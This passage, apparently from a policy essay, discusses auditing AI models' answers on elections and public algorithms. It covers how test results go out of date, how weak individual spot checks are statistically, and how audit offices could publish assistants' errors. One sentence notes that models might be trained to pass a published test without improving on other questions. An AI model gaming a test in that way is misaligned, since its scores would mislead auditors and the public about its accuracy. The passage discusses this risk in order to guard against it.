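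Test results can go out of date quickly. During States United's second round, Google replaced many of its written election answers with lists of links. To deal with such changes, MIT researchers put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily in 2024, according to Fortune (2025). Companies might also train their models to pass a published test without improving on other questions. Auditors can reduce this risk by publishing their methods and old questions while keeping the next set secret.

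Spot checks by individuals are much weaker. An assistant that is wrong 10 per cent of the time has a 35 per cent chance of passing ten random checks without an error. To be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent, a citizen would need to see about 59 correct answers in a row. At ten minutes each, these checks would take nearly ten hours of the citizen's time, worth about $250, whereas an audit office could do them once for everyone.

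The checks also have to cover the kind of question people will ask. An assistant that gets every polling date right may still be unable to explain a fraud model, and only someone with access to the model can mark its explanation. When an audit office examines a city's algorithm, it could ask the most popular assistants about the algorithm and publish their mistakes with its report. The office would already have found the right answers, which takes the most work.
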